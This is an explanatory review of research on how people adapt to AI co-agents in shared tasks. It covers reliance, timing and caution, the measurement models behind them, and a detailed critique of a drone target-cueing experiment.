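# How people adapt to an AI partner in shared tasks: reliance, timing and caution

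## What it means to adapt to an AI co-agent

Human-agent teaming is the study of people who share a task with an AI system, a robot or a simulated character. The machine, called the co-agent or partner, gives signals or acts in the same task as the person, called the operator. Working with a partner changes what operators do. They leave part of the work to it (reliance), act sooner or later than they would alone (timing), and change how much speed or gain they give up to make mistakes less likely (caution).

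Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026), in *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*, ran an experiment that fits all three into two and a half seconds. The operator wears a virtual-reality headset showing the view from a self-flying drone, 25 metres above dim, thinly planted country. There is an object on the ground every 300 metres, and as it comes into view, a reticle (a marker like a gunsight) appears over it. The reticle is red if the AI has classed the object as a target and blue if it has classed it as a non-target. The operator presses one of two joystick buttons to give a verdict, then rates their confidence from 0 to 100. The reticle turns white after two seconds as a warning and vanishes half a second later, after which any answer counts as a miss. The experimenters tell the operator beforehand that the colour is there to help, that the AI makes mistakes and that the final judgement is the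 operator's own.

A cue is anything about the partner that the operator can observe and respond to. The colour and its timing are both cues. In other tasks, cues include movements, hesitations and failures to act.

An operator who sees red and presses "target" without studying the shape underneath is relying on the AI's output instead of their own checking. An operator who answers early because the colour seems to give the answer, or who waits for the colour to appear, has changed their timing. One who takes another half-second to look, at the risk of missing the deadline, is being cautious. These behaviours are distinct in principle but hard to tell apart in a log of button presses, since a slow answer may come from a careful operator, one who was waiting for the colour, or one whom the colour confused.

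Compliance is simpler to observe. It means doing what a cue indicates, whether or not the cue is right. But compliance with a correct cue reveals very little about whether the operator relied on it. When the reticle is red and the object is a target, an operator who recognised the target unaided presses the same button as one who never looked at it. Their responses can differ only when the AI makes a mistake, so experimenters build mistakes in. Relying on a partner when it is wrong, or when it fails to act, is overreliance. Some errors that look like overreliance may not be, because people also misjudge dim shapes without an AI. Careful researchers need to know how often that happens.

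### Trust without reliance, and reliance without trust

Adapting to an AI co-agent involves more than trust. *Trust in automation*, a review by Lee and See (2004), gives the standard definition of trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is a behaviour, and the review links it to trust through a sequence taken from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions turn into behaviour as far as circumstances allow.

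Trust and reliance can differ at the last step. An operator who thinks poorly of the drone AI may still follow its colour because the light is bad, the deadline is close and a doubtful hint is better than a guess. An operator may also think highly of the AI but never use it, having recognised the object before the colour appeared. Lee and See describe a similar case in older automation, where operators who trust a system and mean to use it may not have time to switch it on, or may find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Workload and people's confidence in their own skill also affect whether they rely on the system.

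*Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review of more recent experiments, reports the same gap between trust and reliance. In one study it cites, assertive wording made people rely more on an AI without making them trust it more. In another, scarcity and time pressure increased dependence. Researchers therefore cannot safely infer trust from behaviour or predict behaviour from a questionnaire. The drone experiment has "trust" in its title, but the rating operators give after each object measures confidence in their own decision, not trust in the AI.

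### Misuse, disuse and the silent alarm

Most of this vocabulary is older than current AI. It comes from human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, and especially from research on autopilots, alarms and industrial controllers.

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) described three ways in which people and organisations go wrong with automation. Misuse is overreliance, which leads to lapses in monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect of automation that would have helped. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a function without considering the effect on the people left working around it. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its crew did not step in after the automated navigation failed. They illustrate disuse with paper mills where some operators rejected automated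 controllers.

False alarms are a common cause of disuse, according to Parasuraman and Riley, and they often occur because designers ignored how rare the dangerous condition is. Suppose that one check in a thousand has a fault, and that an alarm catches every fault but also goes off in one percent of fault-free checks. In a thousand checks it will go off about eleven times, and about ten of those alarms will be false, so it is understandable if an operator starts to ignore it.

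Lee and See focus mainly on how well trust matches capability, which they call calibration, drawing on work by Bonnie Muir (1987) and by Lee and Neville Moray (1994). Overtrust is trust that exceeds what the system can do, and distrust is trust that falls short of it. They also consider resolution, which is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. Resolution is poor if an operator trusts two AIs equally when one is right 78 percent of the time and the other 90 percent. Calibration has become the usual way of stating the goal for human-AI teams, but it is harder to check. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* (2026) points out that a direct test needs independent evidence of how well the system performs. That study had no such evidence and instead asked users to judge their own calibration.

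Even a well-calibrated operator, who knows that the drone AI is right 78 percent of the time, does not know whether it is right about the object now in view. For that reason, some researchers measure people's actions rather than their attitudes. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a study of undersea threat detection, defines misuse as the share of wrong cues that people accepted and disuse as the share of correct cues that they rejected.

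In research on alarms, Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, drew a narrower distinction between compliance, which means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance, which means taking no precautions of one's own while it is silent. *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) had already raised this distinction as a possibility. Compliance and reliance can differ widely in the same person. For example, someone whose smoke detector goes off whenever they make toast may ignore the alarm but still sleep soundly when it is silent.

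*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007) describes the expected pattern, in which more false alarms make people less willing to act when the alarm sounds (the "cry wolf" effect), and more missed events make them less willing to rely on its silence. However, several experiments have found that false alarms reduce both.

The drone AI is never silent, since it gives every object a colour, but part of Meyer's point still applies. Each block of the experiment has 20 targets and 30 non-targets. If an AI with 78 percent accuracy errs equally often on both, a red reticle is right about 70 percent of the time and a blue one about 84 percent. Red is therefore less reliable than blue, even though the AI has a single accuracy figure, and an operator who trusts them equally will trust red too much or blue too little.

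In research on AI partners, "reliance" usually refers to any case in which the partner's output or action replaces the person's own checking or action. The word has a narrower meaning in the alarm literature.

### What the partner does, when it does it, and what people think it is

Two partners can differ in what they do, when they do it, and what people have been told about them. These are separate causes, so an experiment that changes several at once cannot show which of them affected the operator.

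The drone experiment has this difficulty because the AI's accuracy changed along with its speed. Each operator completed three blocks with a fast AI, which coloured the reticle without delay and was right 78 percent of the time, and three with a slow AI, which took about 0.9 to 1.6 seconds to show its colour and was right 90 percent of the time. Waiting for the slow AI used up between a third and two thirds of the time allowed. Baker and colleagues attribute the difference in people's mistakes to timing, and they may well be right, since a late colour gives the operator a chance to look first. But separating the effects of timing and accuracy would also require testing a fast AI that is right 90 percent of the time and a slow one that is right 78 percent of the time.

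People were told the same thing about the AI throughout, that it was there to help and that it was imperfect. Other experimenters instead keep the partner's behaviour fixed and change only its description, so that some participants believe they are working with a person and others with a machine. Such beliefs can themselves have effects. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment on group idea generation that separated what a teammate really was from what participants believed it was. People felt more capable of creative work when they thought their teammates were robots.

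Circumstances also affect how people behave, and their effects are easy to mistake for a response to the partner. *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (2025), an earlier study with the same drone task, included flights in both midday light and low light. If people follow the colour more closely in low light, it may be because they can see less, even if their opinion of the AI hasn't changed.

The drone AI follows its program whatever the operator does, so only the human adapts. *Identifying Interaction Patterns of Tangible Co-Adaptations in Human-Robot Team Behaviors* (van Zoelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2021) defines co-adaptation as at least two parties changing their behaviour or their picture of the situation at the same time while they work together. Its models for this are a rider with a horse and a blind person with a guide dog. Co-adaptation is closer to what a long partnership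 would involve, but it is much harder to analyse because each party is responding to the other's changes.

### How the experiments are built

Some experiments use a within-subject design, in which every participant works under every condition. Each person serves as their own comparison, so a small group can reveal a fairly small effect. The drone experiment, with 17 people in its analysis, used this design. Its weakness is carry-over, where practice, fatigue or a bad experience with one AI can affect behaviour with the next. Baker and colleagues gave everyone the blocks in the same order, which spreads practice and fatigue equally across participants but cannot remove an effect of which condition came first.

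In a between-subject design, each participant experiences only one condition, so nothing carries over from one condition to another. But people differ a great deal in speed and boldness, so the study needs a larger sample to detect the effect of the condition. The design suits experiments that vary what people are told about their partner, since a participant who hears two descriptions of the same partner may guess the purpose of the study.

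Experimenters must also decide what controls the partner. A scripted partner follows a program that sets its errors and delays in advance, so every operator faces comparable behaviour and the experimenter knows exactly when the partner was wrong. However, a scripted partner cannot adjust to the operator.

In a Wizard-of-Oz design, a hidden person plays the AI, which allows flexible behaviour that no available system can produce. But the hidden person also adapts, and may treat one participant differently from the next. In van Zoelen and colleagues' experiment, eighteen people each led, or followed, a robot on a leash through a search task. Only the robot knew where the hidden objects were, and only the person could see the way to the goal. *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (Kumar, Chen and Wang, 2024) lists the robot as remotely controlled. The participants and the robot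 did respond to each other, but this is weaker evidence about how people adapt to a robot that makes its own decisions.

### Which tasks and measures dominate

Two reviews survey the field, and much of the research they cover is quite different from the example of the drone operator's two and a half seconds. Wang and colleagues began with about 6,000 search results and kept 133 papers from 2007 to 2024, all with human participants and all from human-computer interaction venues. Healthcare and personal assistance are the most common practical applications, and programming, writing and drawing also appear often, while driving and aviation together account for three papers. In the laboratory, participants typically classify or predict something with an AI's advice, such as by labeling images, moderating content, or estimating someone's income or risk of reoffending. These tasks suit the study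 of reliance, but few of them require anyone to move or to act at a particular instant.

The measures in these papers tend to be self-reports. Researchers ask people about trust, satisfaction, preference and the partner's usefulness, and report the answers alongside accuracy, efficiency or the quality of the result. There are established scales for trust, but Wang and colleagues found no widely accepted ones for the attitudes used as proxies for it, so two papers that both report "satisfaction" may have measured different things. Researchers mostly study timing as a feature of conversation, such as whether a team member delays or withholds an opinion.

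Kumar and colleagues looked specifically for studies of partners that learn from each other. Their 77 papers, all from before January 2024, involve more robots and more physical interaction, including rehabilitation devices, brain-computer interfaces, search and rescue, and a simulated restaurant with a robot waiter. The samples are small. Fifteen papers had fewer than ten participants, and 23 gave no participant numbers, some because they were purely conceptual. Most of the work took place in laboratories. The reviewers left out studies focused on motor adaptation, so their collection under-represents research on how people adjust their movements to a machine.

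Both reviews stop in 2024, so the learning agents they cover are much weaker than current ones. Scripted partners become outdated more slowly because an experimenter can give them any error rate or delay.

Among the papers Kumar and colleagues collected, the most common performance measure is effectiveness (24 papers), followed by efficiency (15) and accuracy (10). It was not always clear whether accuracy referred to the finished task or the algorithm. Scores like these measure the team as a whole, so they are a poor guide to who adapted. If a person and a learning robot finish faster on the tenth round than on the first, the person may have learned the robot's habits, the robot may have learned the person's, or the person may have stopped checking the robot's work.

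## How reliance, timing and caution are measured

A team's score does not show who adapted, so experimenters also record what the operator does. They measure how often people follow the partner's cues, how long they take to answer and when they stop a risky process. They also log how often people act, how fast they move, how much distance they keep and when they take or hand over control. Each measure can have several causes. Experimenters rule out some of these by comparing the results with a condition without the partner. To help separate the rest, they use two mathematical models, one of choices alone and one of choices together with their timing.

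### Following right and wrong cues

The simplest measure of reliance is how often people follow the partner's cues, counted separately for right and wrong cues. The count for wrong cues is inflated by errors people would have made without the partner, which can be common. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, reanalysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 human judgements, on subjects from skin cancer to deepfake videos. When one person judging alone had disagreed with an AI that was wrong, a second person who also had not seen the AI's answer gave the AI's wrong answer 53 percent of the time. If the second person had seen the AI's answer first, an experimenter might have counted all of those errors as overreliance.

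One safeguard is to ask people for their own answer, then show them the advice and let them revise. Only cases where their first answer differs from the advice are informative. However, people who have just committed to an answer may be reluctant to drop it. Where people see the cue from the start, as in the drone task, the experimenter needs a comparison group that works without the AI. Suppose 40 percent of unaided people disagree with the AI about a case, but only 25 percent of aided people do. The advice has then changed the answers of 15 out of every 40 people who would otherwise have disagreed, an acceptance rate of 37.5 percent. Berger and colleagues used both methods, depending on the dataset.

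Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out signals from noise, divides advice-taking into an ability to tell right advice from wrong and a general willingness to accept advice. The hit rate (HR) is the share of correct advice that people accept, and the false-alarm rate (FAR) is the share of wrong advice that they accept, both among cases where they had first disagreed. From these come two quantities:

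d′ = z(HR) − z(FAR)

c = −½ [z(HR) + z(FAR)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. A larger d′ means better discrimination. The response bias c is negative for people who tend to accept advice and positive for people who tend to reject it.

In Berger and colleagues' data, people who disagreed with the AI adopted its answer in 34 percent of cases when it was right and in 20 percent when it was wrong. Those averages give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63. Someone with that d′ who had to choose between one right and one wrong piece of advice would pick the right one about 62 percent of the time. So these people were poor at telling right advice from wrong and took rather little advice overall.

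The same rates determine how accurate the person and the AI are together. If p<sub>H</sub> is the person's accuracy alone and p<sub>AI</sub> is the AI's, joint accuracy is

p<sub>H</sub> p<sub>AI</sub> + p<sub>H</sub> (1 − p<sub>AI</sub>)(1 − FAR) + (1 − p<sub>H</sub>) p<sub>AI</sub> HR

The first term covers cases where both are right, the second covers cases where the person rightly rejects wrong advice, and the third covers cases where the person was wrong but accepts correct advice. If a person is right 70 percent of the time and the AI is right 77 percent of the time, the average across the ten datasets, the acceptance rates above give 53.9 + 12.9 + 7.9, or about 75 percent. That is better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone, so this person would do better by accepting all of the AI's advice. The formula assumes that people never change their minds when the AI agrees with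 them, and that the person and the AI make errors independently. The second assumption is generous, because people and AI systems often fail on the same cases.

Researchers also use c to describe responses to the task itself, so its meaning depends on the study. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some received an AI recommendation, which was right 70 percent of the time, while others explored the AI's evidence without one. Accuracy did not differ detectably, but people who got recommendations needed less evidence before they reported a theme, and so had a lower c. Here c describes readiness to report a theme, whereas in Berger and colleagues' analysis it describes readiness to accept advice. A person could become readier to report themes while rejecting more of the AI's recommendations.

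### Trust and reliance in the same study

Researchers who study how well people use advice disagree about what to measure. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. They found that the literature often uses "appropriate reliance" interchangeably with "appropriate trust", or to mean any adoption of advice. Twenty of the 22 experiments measured behaviour and also collected ratings, most often of confidence, trust, usefulness and understanding. Such ratings do not validate a measure of reliance, since people may report high trust in a system merely because it agrees with them.

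Some behavioural measures have a similar weakness. Eight experiments used the agreement fraction (how often people's answers match the AI's) and eight used the switch fraction (how often people change their answer after seeing the AI's). Neither accounts for whether the advice was right. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, but on that measure a person who ignored the AI and was right scores the same as one who was right only because of the AI's advice.

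Definitions of overreliance also conflict. Ten of the experiments used what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, which counts a person as overreliant if they give a wrong answer, see the AI give the same wrong answer, and keep it. Another ten used a newer definition that excludes this case because the person never had to choose between their own answer and the AI's. Two papers can therefore report different rates of overreliance from identical behaviour. The newer definition has two measures, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, which in a two-choice task amount to the hit rate and one minus the false-alarm rate, respectively.

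The review probably understates the problem, because Raees and Papangelis excluded experiments that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching. The 22 experiments they kept are therefore among the more careful ones.

### Response time and the drift-diffusion model

A short response time can mean that the operator was careless, that the object was easy to see, or that the operator had already decided from the cue before looking. A long one may only mean that there was more to read. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people given only a recommendation took 28.9 seconds on average, while those who explored evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds. Some of that difference must be the time it takes to explore the evidence.

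The drift-diffusion model uses choices and response times together to separate some of these causes. It treats a decision between two answers as a running total of evidence. The total starts somewhere between two boundaries, one for each answer, and moves until it reaches one of them. Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Move*, a review of such models in traffic research, give the standard equation:

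dD = v dt + σ dW

In each instant dt, the total D moves by a steady amount set by the drift rate v, which reflects the strength of the evidence, plus a random change scaled by σ. The separation between the boundaries, a, represents caution, because a person needs more evidence to commit when the boundaries are further apart. The starting point z represents a lean towards one answer before any evidence arrives. The model also adds non-decision time for seeing the object and pressing the button.

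Let the wrong answer lie at 0 and the right one at a, with σ = 1. The chance P of reaching the right answer, and the mean decision time, are then

P = (1 − e<sup>−2vz</sup>) / (1 − e<sup>−2va</sup>)

mean time = (aP − z) / v

When v = 1 and the starting point is halfway between the boundaries, a person with a = 1 is right 73 percent of the time and takes 0.23 seconds on average. Widening a to 2 trades speed for accuracy, raising accuracy to 88 percent and the mean time to 0.76 seconds.

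If a is still 2 but the person leans towards a cue, the total might start 1.5 units along the way to the cued answer instead of 1. In that case z is 1.5 when the cue is right but only 0.5 when it is wrong, because the head start is then towards the wrong answer.

| Setting | a | z | Accuracy | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low caution, no lean | 1 | 0.5 | 73% | 0.23 s |
| High caution, no lean | 2 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 s |
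| High caution, leaning to a right cue | 2 | 1.5 | 97% | 0.44 s |
| High caution, leaning to a wrong cue | 2 | 0.5 | 64% | 0.79 s |

If the cue is right 78 percent of the time, like the fast drone AI, this person averages 0.51 seconds and 90 percent accuracy. They respond a third faster than they did without a cue because the cue supplies part of the evidence they require. Their boundaries have not moved, so they are as cautious as before.

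Someone who ignored the cue could match the leaning person's average speed by narrowing the boundaries to about 1.57, and would be 83 percent accurate whether the cue was right or wrong. Overall mean response time would not distinguish the two people, but comparing their accuracy on trials with right and wrong cues would. The leaning person is also faster when following the cue (0.42 seconds on average) than when going against it (0.99 seconds), while the other person's two averages are equal.

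This account fits a cue that appears when the decision begins. A colour that appears a second later cannot shift the starting point, so it would have to be modelled as a change in the evidence partway through. Even an early cue might affect the drift rather than the starting point, if people keep treating it as evidence while they look.

When models are fitted to real data, the results depend heavily on which parameters the researchers allow to vary. In *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments in which people agreed or disagreed with advice about X-rays of possible fractures. When the label attributed the advice to an AI instead of to humans, people responded 90 milliseconds more slowly in one experiment and 47 in the other, though they agreed with the advice about as often. Greater caution explained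 the delay in a related model, in which each answer has its own running total of evidence. The fits also showed a bias towards agreeing with any advice, 5 to 30 times larger than the effect of the label. The evidence for greater caution was fairly strong in the first experiment but weak in the second, where the estimated probability that people were more cautious with the AI ranged from 31 to 83 percent depending on the type of trial.

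Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025) reached a different conclusion in *A race to belief*. They had 102 students choose between AI and human sources of guidance in 30 imagined situations. The students leaned towards AI for facts and towards people for social matters. In the fitted model, this difference appeared in drift, with almost no bias in the starting point. But the researchers let drift and boundary separation vary between situations while keeping the starting point the same across them, so the model could not have detected a starting bias that differed between factual and social questions. The students also answered with a slider after reading a short text, so their response times are a rough guide to when they decided.

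Bontje and colleagues warn that when the model is fitted, a change in one parameter can offset a change in another, especially with few or noisy observations. Half of the 28 publications they reviewed pooled everyone's data and fitted a single set of parameters, which may not describe any individual.

### Movement, distance and control

When people steer, walk or search with a partner, there may be no single response that researchers can time, so they often count control actions, such as steering corrections or requests for information. A lower count can mean that people are less engaged, or that a good partner has left them less to do. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, people tried to identify the hostile ship among several. With an automated aid, they took fewer steps on average (15.85, against 20.01 without it) and were more accurate. Within each condition, though, people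 who took more steps tended to be more accurate. A researcher who saw only the step counts might have concluded that the aid made people careless.

Steering corrections are ambiguous in the same way. Some of the models that Bontje and colleagues review treat lane keeping as a repeated decision. In these models, the driver accumulates evidence that the car is off its line, corrects when the total reaches a threshold, and starts again. A driver who shares the wheel with an automated system may make fewer corrections because the system holds the car closer to its line, because the driver tolerates larger errors, or because the driver is looking at something else. Recording the car's position too rules out some of these explanations, since a driver who tolerates larger errors will let the car wander further.

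Movement speed can have several causes. A person may walk slowly near a robot out of caution, but also because the robot is in the way, because they are waiting for it to finish, or because they are tired. Distance is even harder to interpret when both can move, since the gap also grows if the robot backs away. Distance and speed also need to be interpreted together. A driver 20 metres behind another car would take two seconds to cover that gap at 10 metres per second, but only one second at 20 metres per second, so a driver who slows down and keeps the same gap has become more cautious.

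Whether people take over or hand over control shows most directly how much they leave to a partner, but it also depends on the rules and the effort involved. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied experienced quiz players whose AI teammates could buzz and answer without asking. A team could mute an AI for the rest of the game, which stopped it from buzzing, but the team still saw its suggestions on questions they discussed together. One team muted an AI that had answered "Willy Wonka" with 90 percent confidence when the answer was Christ. The study could measure handing over control separately from taking advice, because teams could do either one without the other.

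Gor and colleagues found that when teams muted the AI, they did so later than the best possible moment 73 percent of the time. The benchmark was a policy that knew every question and every AI answer in advance. Real teams need several questions to tell a weak AI from one that has missed a few by chance, so muting late is not necessarily overreliance. They add that the muting procedure may have inflated how often teams muted.

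Drivers take over from automation for many reasons that have little to do with trust, such as an approaching exit. Takeover time alone is also a poor measure of caution. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) defines it as the interval from a request, or from an event that calls for action, to the driver's first intervention. It lists 18 variables that affect this interval, including age, mental load, the type of alert and the time available. When a driver takes over unprompted, there may be no request to measure from, so *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) measures how long before the automation disengages the driver first acts. It also cites an earlier finding that takeovers in non-critical situations took from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, so an average would hide most of the variation.

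### Stop points and censoring

In some tasks, the person decides only when to stop. For example, a balloon grows or a ball rolls towards an edge, and the person gains more by waiting but loses everything if they wait too long. Researchers usually take a later stop as a sign of less caution, but it may also come from slow reactions, inattention, a mistaken idea of where the danger lies, or an expectation that the partner will step in.

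The drift-diffusion model is less helpful here because there is only one possible response. With a single boundary, response time depends on the distance between the starting point and the boundary. Bontje and colleagues point out that the model therefore cannot distinguish a shifted start from a shifted boundary. Braking has the same problem, since someone who brakes early because a warning has primed them may produce the same data as someone who needs little evidence to brake.

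Measurement is also harder when the partner can act, because if it stops the ball first, nobody sees when the person would have stopped it. Statisticians call such an observation censored, meaning that the experimenter knows only that the person's stop point lay beyond a certain value. Gor and colleagues had this problem in the quiz. When an AI buzzed early and answered incorrectly, they could not tell whether a human teammate would have got it right.

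Leaving out the censored rounds biases the average waiting time downward, because those are the rounds in which the person would have waited longest. Suppose someone would stop equally often at 2, 4, 6 and 8 seconds, and the partner always acts at 5. The experimenter sees only the stops at 2 and 4 and calculates an average of 3 seconds, when the true average is 5. Entering the partner's time for the missing rounds gives 4, which is still too low. A person who relies heavily on the partner and always waits for it would leave no stop points.

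A burst balloon censors the person's choice in the same way. According to *A Censored Mixture Model for Modeling Risk Taking*, researchers long dealt with this by averaging over only the balloons that had not burst, until Pleskac and colleagues showed that this score is biased. They proposed having people choose the number of pumps in advance, so that every choice is recorded. Others have argued that people behave differently when they plan than when they decide in the moment. People who choose in advance also can't respond to a partner's movements or hesitations during the round.

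The alternative is to keep the task as it is and change the analysis. For each completed round, the model uses the probability of stopping at the observed point. For each censored round, it uses the probability of stopping anywhere beyond the point where the round was cut off. This works if the partner's timing carries no hidden information about when the person would have stopped. A scripted partner that acts at random moments meets that condition, as long as people do not change their plans because they expect it to act. The condition fails if the partner learns the person's habits and steps in when it detects that they are about to wait too long.

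## Experiments in which an AI marks targets or suggests moves

When an AI only marks a target or suggests a move, the operator still makes every decision. The AI never ends a trial early, so experimenters can compare what people choose after right and wrong cues. In the drone experiment by Baker and colleagues, the AI was wrong often enough to show how closely people followed it.

The 17 operators, aged 24 on average, each judged 150 objects with each AI. The experimenters halved the light and lowered the sun by nine degrees to make the objects hard to recognise. The fast AI was 78 percent accurate and the slow AI 90 percent, so each operator would have received about 33 wrong colours from the fast AI and about 15 from the slow one.

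| | Fast AI | Slow AI |
|---|---|---|
| Operators' accuracy when the colour was right | 87.1% | 90.3% |
| Operators' accuracy when the colour was wrong | 50.2% | 61.1% |
| Operators' accuracy overall | 79.0% | 87.4% |
| The AI's own accuracy | 78% | 90% |

Baker and colleagues report the first two rows. The overall figures come from weighting those rows by how often each AI was right:

fast: 0.78 × 87.1 + 0.22 × 50.2 = 79.0

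slow: 0.90 × 90.3 + 0.10 × 61.1 = 87.4

Operators therefore did about one point better with the fast AI than they would have by copying every colour, and between two and three points worse with the slow one. Neither difference is large for a sample of 17. The experiment had no condition without an AI, so it cannot show whether people did better with either AI than they would have alone.

About half of the gap between 79.0 and 87.4 percent comes from the slow AI being right more often. If the fast AI had been right 90 percent of the time and people had responded to its right and wrong colours as they actually did, their overall accuracy would have been 83.4 percent.

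### "Blind compliance" and "cognitive conflict"

Baker and colleagues attribute the fast AI's effect on people's mistakes to "blind compliance", because its colour arrived before operators had looked properly. They argue that the slow AI's colour arrived after operators had formed their own impression, so a wrong colour caused "cognitive conflict", in which operators hesitated but often kept to their own view.

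"Blind compliance" is too strong. Operators who copied every colour would have been right every time the colour was right and wrong every time it was wrong, so they would have scored 100 and 0 percent instead of 87.1 and 50.2. For a rough estimate of how much they did copy, suppose that operators copy the colour on a share k of trials and judge the object for themselves on the rest, with accuracy u:

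accuracy with a right colour = k + (1 − k)u

accuracy with a wrong colour = (1 − k)u

The difference between the two is k, which is 37 percent for the fast AI and 29 percent for the slow one. On this estimate, operators judged for themselves on most trials with either AI. But the model is crude, and people may instead have looked at every object while leaning towards the cued answer, as with a shifted starting point in the drift-diffusion model. The averages would also be the same if a few operators always copied the colour and the others never did.

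There is less evidence for "cognitive conflict". Hesitation should lengthen response times, but Baker and colleagues do not report response times for the two AIs. They recorded brain activity with scalp electrodes and trained a program on each operator's recordings to predict whether the object was a target. Adding the program's predictions to the operators' answers improved the accuracy of simulated teams when the colour was wrong. However, each recording they analysed ended 0.8 seconds after the reticle appeared, and the slow AI took at least 0.9 seconds to show its colour. The program may have detected the operator's response to the object, but it had no data on any conflict with the colour.

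Some operators probably answered before the slow colour appeared, because they were told to respond as quickly and accurately as possible and the colour could take up to 1.6 seconds. There is also a hint of this in the brain-signal analysis, which compared several upper limits on response time. The limits chosen for the slow AI included 1.2 seconds, and operators who answered within that time had at most 0.3 seconds to see the colour and act on it, which is very little.

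Operators who answered before the colour appeared could not be misled by it, so early answers would raise accuracy on wrong cues without any conflict. If about a fifth of answers came before the colour, the estimated rate of copying among the rest would rise from 29 to 37 percent, the same as for the fast AI. Operators who saw the slow AI's colour before answering might therefore have followed it as closely as they followed the fast AI's.

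The deadline is a further complication, because a colour that took 1.6 seconds to appear was visible for only 0.4 seconds before the reticle turned white. Because the deadline was fixed, operators could also learn how long they could safely wait for the colour. Van Maanen and colleagues avoided this in their X-ray task by telling people to hurry after a delay that varied unpredictably from trial to trial.

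### Changing timing or reliability alone

Other experiments have changed reliability and timing separately, though not in the drone task. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* varied the aid's reliability while keeping the speed of its cues the same. People reached correct answers slightly faster with the more reliable aid. They were fastest with no aid, perhaps because a cue takes time to read and weigh. Reliability alone can therefore change people's pace, and may have done so in the drone task.

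In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people pairs of face photographs for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and asked whether both showed the same person. People first answered alone, then saw a simulated AI's answer and gave a final one. The AI was right 92.3 percent of the time at all three durations, and people knew this.

The AI's verdict improved accuracy at all three viewing times, with the greatest gains under higher time pressure, but wrong verdicts lowered accuracy at all three. The larger gains under time pressure may mean that people rely more on an AI when they have seen less for themselves, but they could also arise because people who start from lower accuracy have more to gain from an AI that is usually right. The AI made only two errors at each viewing time, so there is little data on overreliance. An earlier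 version of the experiment with an easier set of faces showed the same pattern, but its effects were not statistically significant.

*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* is closer to the comparison Baker and colleagues wanted to make. In one condition, people saw the AI's advice only if it contradicted the answer they had just given, and they followed it less than people who saw advice from the start. They kept a correct answer 84 percent of the time when the AI wrongly contradicted it, but they also kept a wrong answer 41 percent of the time when the AI was right. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two ways of giving advice.

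These findings make it plausible that the drone AI's delay protected people by letting them look first, but they don't show how much of the 11-point difference on wrong cues came from the delay. The face-matching advice was also unusual because it appeared only when there was a disagreement, which may have made people more cautious.

### Groups that share one AI

Baker and colleagues were mainly interested in teams. If several operators see the same wrong colour, they may all make the same mistake, and a vote will not correct it. According to *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), a majority vote works well only if each member is right more often than chance and the members' errors are not highly correlated. If three people are each right 70 percent of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote will be right 78 percent of the time. If all three copy the same AI, the vote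 is no more accurate than the AI.

Baker and colleagues simulated the teams in the drone experiment by combining the operators' separate answers afterwards into every possible team of two, four, six or eight, giving quick answers more weight than slow ones. This is a reasonable model of remote operators whose answers go into a central tally, but not of a crew that discusses what it sees. It also makes the dataset look larger than it is, because 17 people can form 24,310 different teams of eight, and each person belongs to nearly half of them. Baker and colleagues cite more than 11.7 million simulated decisions as grounds for statistical confidence, but these all reuse 17 people's answers to about 300 objects each.

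Teams of eight with the slow AI were 100 percent accurate whether the colour was right or wrong. With the fast AI, they were 99.0 percent accurate when the colour was right and 74.2 percent accurate when it was wrong. Baker and colleagues conclude that the fast AI made people's errors highly correlated and that the slow AI left them more independent.

The simulated teams' failure to reach 100 percent is not evidence that individuals' errors were correlated. With the fast AI, individuals judged wrongly marked objects correctly only 50.2 percent of the time, so a simple majority vote would have stayed close to 50 percent even if their errors had been fully independent. The simulated teams did much better than that, perhaps because quick answers counted for more.

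The teams' perfect score with the slow AI is harder to explain. If five or more of the 17 operators err on an object, some team of eight will include five of them, and a simple majority vote will fail. For every team to be right every time, no more than four operators could err on any object. That would require individual accuracy of at least 76 percent, but it was 61.1 percent. The weighting might explain the perfect score if wrong answers came so late that they hardly counted. Missed deadlines may also have counted as errors for individuals but been left out of the team votes. In either case, the recovery would depend on when people answered and would not show that their errors were independent.

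Even with the fast AI, voting raised overall accuracy from 79 percent for individuals to about 94 percent for teams of eight. These figures weight the results for right and wrong colours as before.

### The earlier study of workload

*Human-AI Teaming Under Deception*, the same group's 2025 study, is better evidence of shared errors because it includes simple majority votes. The experimenters varied the light instead of the AI, and people were slower and less accurate in dim light than at midday. When the colour was also wrong, individuals were right 43.5 percent of the time and teams of eight 42.6 percent.

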